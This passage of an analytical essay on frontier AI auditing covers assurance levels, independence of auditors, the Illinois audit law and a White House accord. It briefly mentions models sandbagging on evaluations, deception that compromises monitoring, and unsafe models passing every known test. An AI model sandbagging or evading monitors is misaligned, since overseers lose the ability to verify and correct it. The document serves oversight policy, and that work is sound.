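These figures hold only if the reviewer reports the problems she finds. Suppose the reviewer in the bottom row wants to keep the client and dismisses a quarter of them. Then 36 unsafe models pass instead of 18, and the probability that a model she passes is unsafe nearly doubles to 6.1%. If the reviewer who only reads did the same, that probability would rise only from 10.7% to 11.6%, because she finds fewer problems to dismiss. Independence from the client therefore matters most for the assessors with the best evidence.

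Outside auditors can find some problems just by reading a safety case. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case found that it left out severe accidents. They didn't need new test results to see this because the gap was in the argument.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes ranking audits of AI companies on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident the auditor is in her conclusion, so an audit can have a high level even if she concludes that the company's safeguards are very poor.

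| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor can find | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with some safeguards switched off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between paperwork and practice; any concealment |
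| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; safety cases; staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results | Problems in areas she did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Every model, record and decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
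| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even with small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company tells her without checking it. Independence of evidence begins at AAL-2, where she repeats a sample of the company's own evaluations and checks that the model she is examining is the one in use. The requirements for independence of interest also get stricter at higher levels, and by AAL-3 someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit.

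Higher levels also cover more of the company. A developer runs many versions of its models, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools, so an auditor who is right about the best-known product may still be wrong about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this "portfolio blindness". For example, an auditor who tested only Anthropic's public product would have found the biological weapons filters working and missed the contractors who used the models without them. A company may also protect its public service well but its model files badly, and a thief who copied the files could run the model without any filters.

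In January, the proposal described only AAL-1 as immediately achievable. It projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026 with enough investment, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 in 2027 at the earliest. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants mostly work with two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, usually in a review, an accountant asks management questions, checks whether the figures look plausible, and reports that nothing she saw suggests they are materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, she does a full audit, in which she tests records, gets confirmations from outsiders, and states that the accounts are fairly presented.

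AAL-1 closely resembles a review. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives a sample conclusion for this level, in which a three-week evaluation "found no evidence" that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The paper acknowledges that some other fields would not call this an audit. The sample conclusion for AAL-2 is positive, stating that the auditors reproduced the company's capability evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release procedure.

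AAL-2 still falls short of reasonable assurance in one respect, which is that the auditor assumes the company is not actively deceiving her. A financial auditor has to plan for fraud as well as honest mistakes. An ordinary financial audit seems to fit between AAL-2 and AAL-3, though no financial auditor has the continuous access that AAL-3 requires. In aviation and nuclear power, "reasonable assurance" means a higher degree of confidence than it does in financial auditing, so an AI auditor who uses the term should say which meaning she intends.

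### What the levels leave open

The levels specify what an auditor sees and for how long, but not how probable her conclusion is. Two AAL-2 auditors could both find nothing wrong, and the remaining risk could be 1% in one case and 10% in the other, depending on how often their tests miss unsafe models.

The proposal has no rule for combining findings either. At AAL-2, specialists in subjects such as security and biology may work under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole. Suppose that three of them are each 95% confident in their own part, and that the overall conclusion needs all three to be right. Adding up their 5% doubts guarantees only 85% confidence in the conclusion, though the true figure could be as high as 95% if all three would be wrong in the same cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* leaves the combining of findings to future research aimed at producing an "organizational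 safety and security case", and describes the levels as an early step towards one.

The levels also address deception by the company more than deception by the model. An AAL-2 auditor does look for sandbagging, partly by examining the model's internal workings. But even at AAL-3, the proposal lists unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the remaining uncertainties. A company could show its auditors everything and still have an unsafe model that passes every known test. AAL-4 calls for several audit teams with no shared dependencies, which would help if one team made a mistake, but all the teams would still be limited to existing methods.

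### The audit that Illinois requires

On July 6, 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. From January 1, 2028, frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor every year. The engrossed text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must get all the materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's summary of the bill as passed, describes the same terms.

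The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties and assesses its internal controls in detail. The main duties are to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The developer writes this framework and sets its thresholds, so it could write a lenient framework and comply with it fully. Confirming that compliance would be like confirming that a company followed its own accounting manual without checking whether the manual produces correct accounts.

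One duty in the same section of the bill goes further by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who checks compliance with the whole section might therefore have to decide whether a rating such as "low" was misleading, which would bring her close to giving an opinion on the developer's assurance judgment. An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith makes this less demanding than it sounds, because a wrong rating could still be reasonable.

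The Illinois bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't specify how probable that harm must be. It also doesn't specify how confident the auditor must be or how she should combine her evidence. It requires her to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally means the AICPA's standards for auditing financial statements, which require reasonable assurance. It is unclear whether the legislators meant those standards, which in any case give no guidance on how to weigh a red-team result against a capability score.

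Other American lawmakers have been more hesitant. New York's legislature originally passed a similar audit requirement in its RAISE Act, but the requirement was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", under which the government would license the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has told its officials to study whether a system of such organisations would work.

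### What the White House Accord adds

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) are due to hire outside auditors much sooner. Their executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it has four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment
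- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who also checks this
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

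The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors will presumably use. Auditors could usefully spend the month learning how the company works. If they help write the standards instead, they will later be reviewing their own work.

An auditor under the accord has to judge whether the controls are working. In the audit model, that judgment is evidence about control risk. She doesn't have to say whether the AI model is safe enough to release. Like the Illinois law, the four layers and the new deadlines don't specify a required level of confidence or a way to combine evidence.

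International agreement is at an earlier stage. Leaders of nine countries and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on November 9. They support "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" and promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with findings published in a standard format. That would at least make results easier to compare. But developers promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate", and of the six companies in the accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed the declaration.

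### Who pays the auditor, and who is qualified

The accord does not define who counts as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap, because two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An evaluator might agree to a narrow scope or test controls she helped design. The objection is sound, although Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and stricter qualifications for auditors could benefit her business.

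Illinois addresses part of the problem of auditor independence by banning financial interests and fees that depend on the result. However, the audit provisions in the engrossed bill still let the developer choose its auditor and switch to a different one next year. An auditor who wants to be hired again therefore has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is fixed. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. It also proposes a body like the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These measures seem more useful than a general promise of independence because outsiders could check whether people followed them.

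Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. The proposal very loosely estimates $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. Even for the smallest company that the Illinois law covers, $1 million would be about 0.2% of annual revenue. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, including failing to have the audit done, and $3 million for each later one. A developer that skipped its first audit might therefore be fined no more than the audit would have cost. For smaller developers outside the law, $1 million could be prohibitive, and Desai warns that standards need to be practical for them too.

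Qualified auditors may be harder to find than funding. People who test models know about attacks and elicitation, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and records. Desai points out that neither background is enough to audit a whole AI system. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes teams of auditors from different fields under one lead. The AICPA, an accountants' association, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, already offer a joint service that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests.

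A shortage of auditors can also make evidence less independent across the industry. Suppose each audit firm has a 5% chance of using a seriously flawed method. If the six companies in the accord hire six unrelated firms, there is a 26% chance that at least one company gets a flawed audit, but almost no chance that all of them do. If they all hire the same firm, there is a 5% chance that all six audits are flawed in the same way, with no other firm's results to reveal the flaw.

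### Auditing without an agreed standard

Auditors need a standard to judge their findings against, but there is no agreed standard for how safe a frontier model must be. Critics could reasonably argue that without one, audits will become a box-ticking exercise, and *Frontier AI Auditing* raises the same concern.

Its answer is that auditors can begin with what the company itself claims. An auditor doesn't need a national standard to check whether a filter runs on all the traffic the company says it covers, or whether staff followed the release procedure. Several of the failures in the previous section were of this kind. This approach works well for facts about safeguards, but it does not help with the final judgment. An auditor can't verify a developer's claim that its risk is "low" until somebody defines the word.

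Starting AI audits before a complete standard exists is probably better than waiting for one. Financial auditors did not wait, and they learned partly by comparing the plans that different accountants drew up for the same case. Two AI auditing firms could deliberately make a similar comparison by assessing the same evidence and publishing how far their conclusions differ.

### Auditors on the developer's staff

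The accord's second layer resembles the internal audit function that Gomez and colleagues discuss. Internal auditors do not run the controls they check. Unlike most outside assessors, they could examine year-round how the whole company manages risk.

The timing of audits matters a lot for AI. If a safeguard fails at a random moment, an annual audit that always catches such failures will find it six months later on average, and a monthly check will find it about two weeks later. Anthropic's filters were off for the contractors for eleven months. An internal auditor who compared the list of user groups with the filter's records each month could have found this early, provided she knew that the contractors' traffic existed. Internal auditors also don't have to negotiate for access, and the developer worries less about trade secrets leaking.

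Internal auditors lack independence of interest because the developer employs them, and many AI company staff own shares in their employer. Reporting to an independent board committee reduces pressure from managers but not the influence of owning shares. Internal auditors may also have adopted the company's assumptions about which threats are realistic. Internal audit can therefore lower control risk, but it can't replace the outside auditor.

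An outside auditor can use the work of the developer's internal audit team, as financial auditors do after checking that a company's internal team is competent and objective and repeating some of its tests. This saves money and gives her records of what happened between her visits. But the more she relies on those records, the closer she comes to reviewing only the developer's own results. She should reserve her own tests for the areas where a mistake would do the most harm, and she should choose those areas herself.
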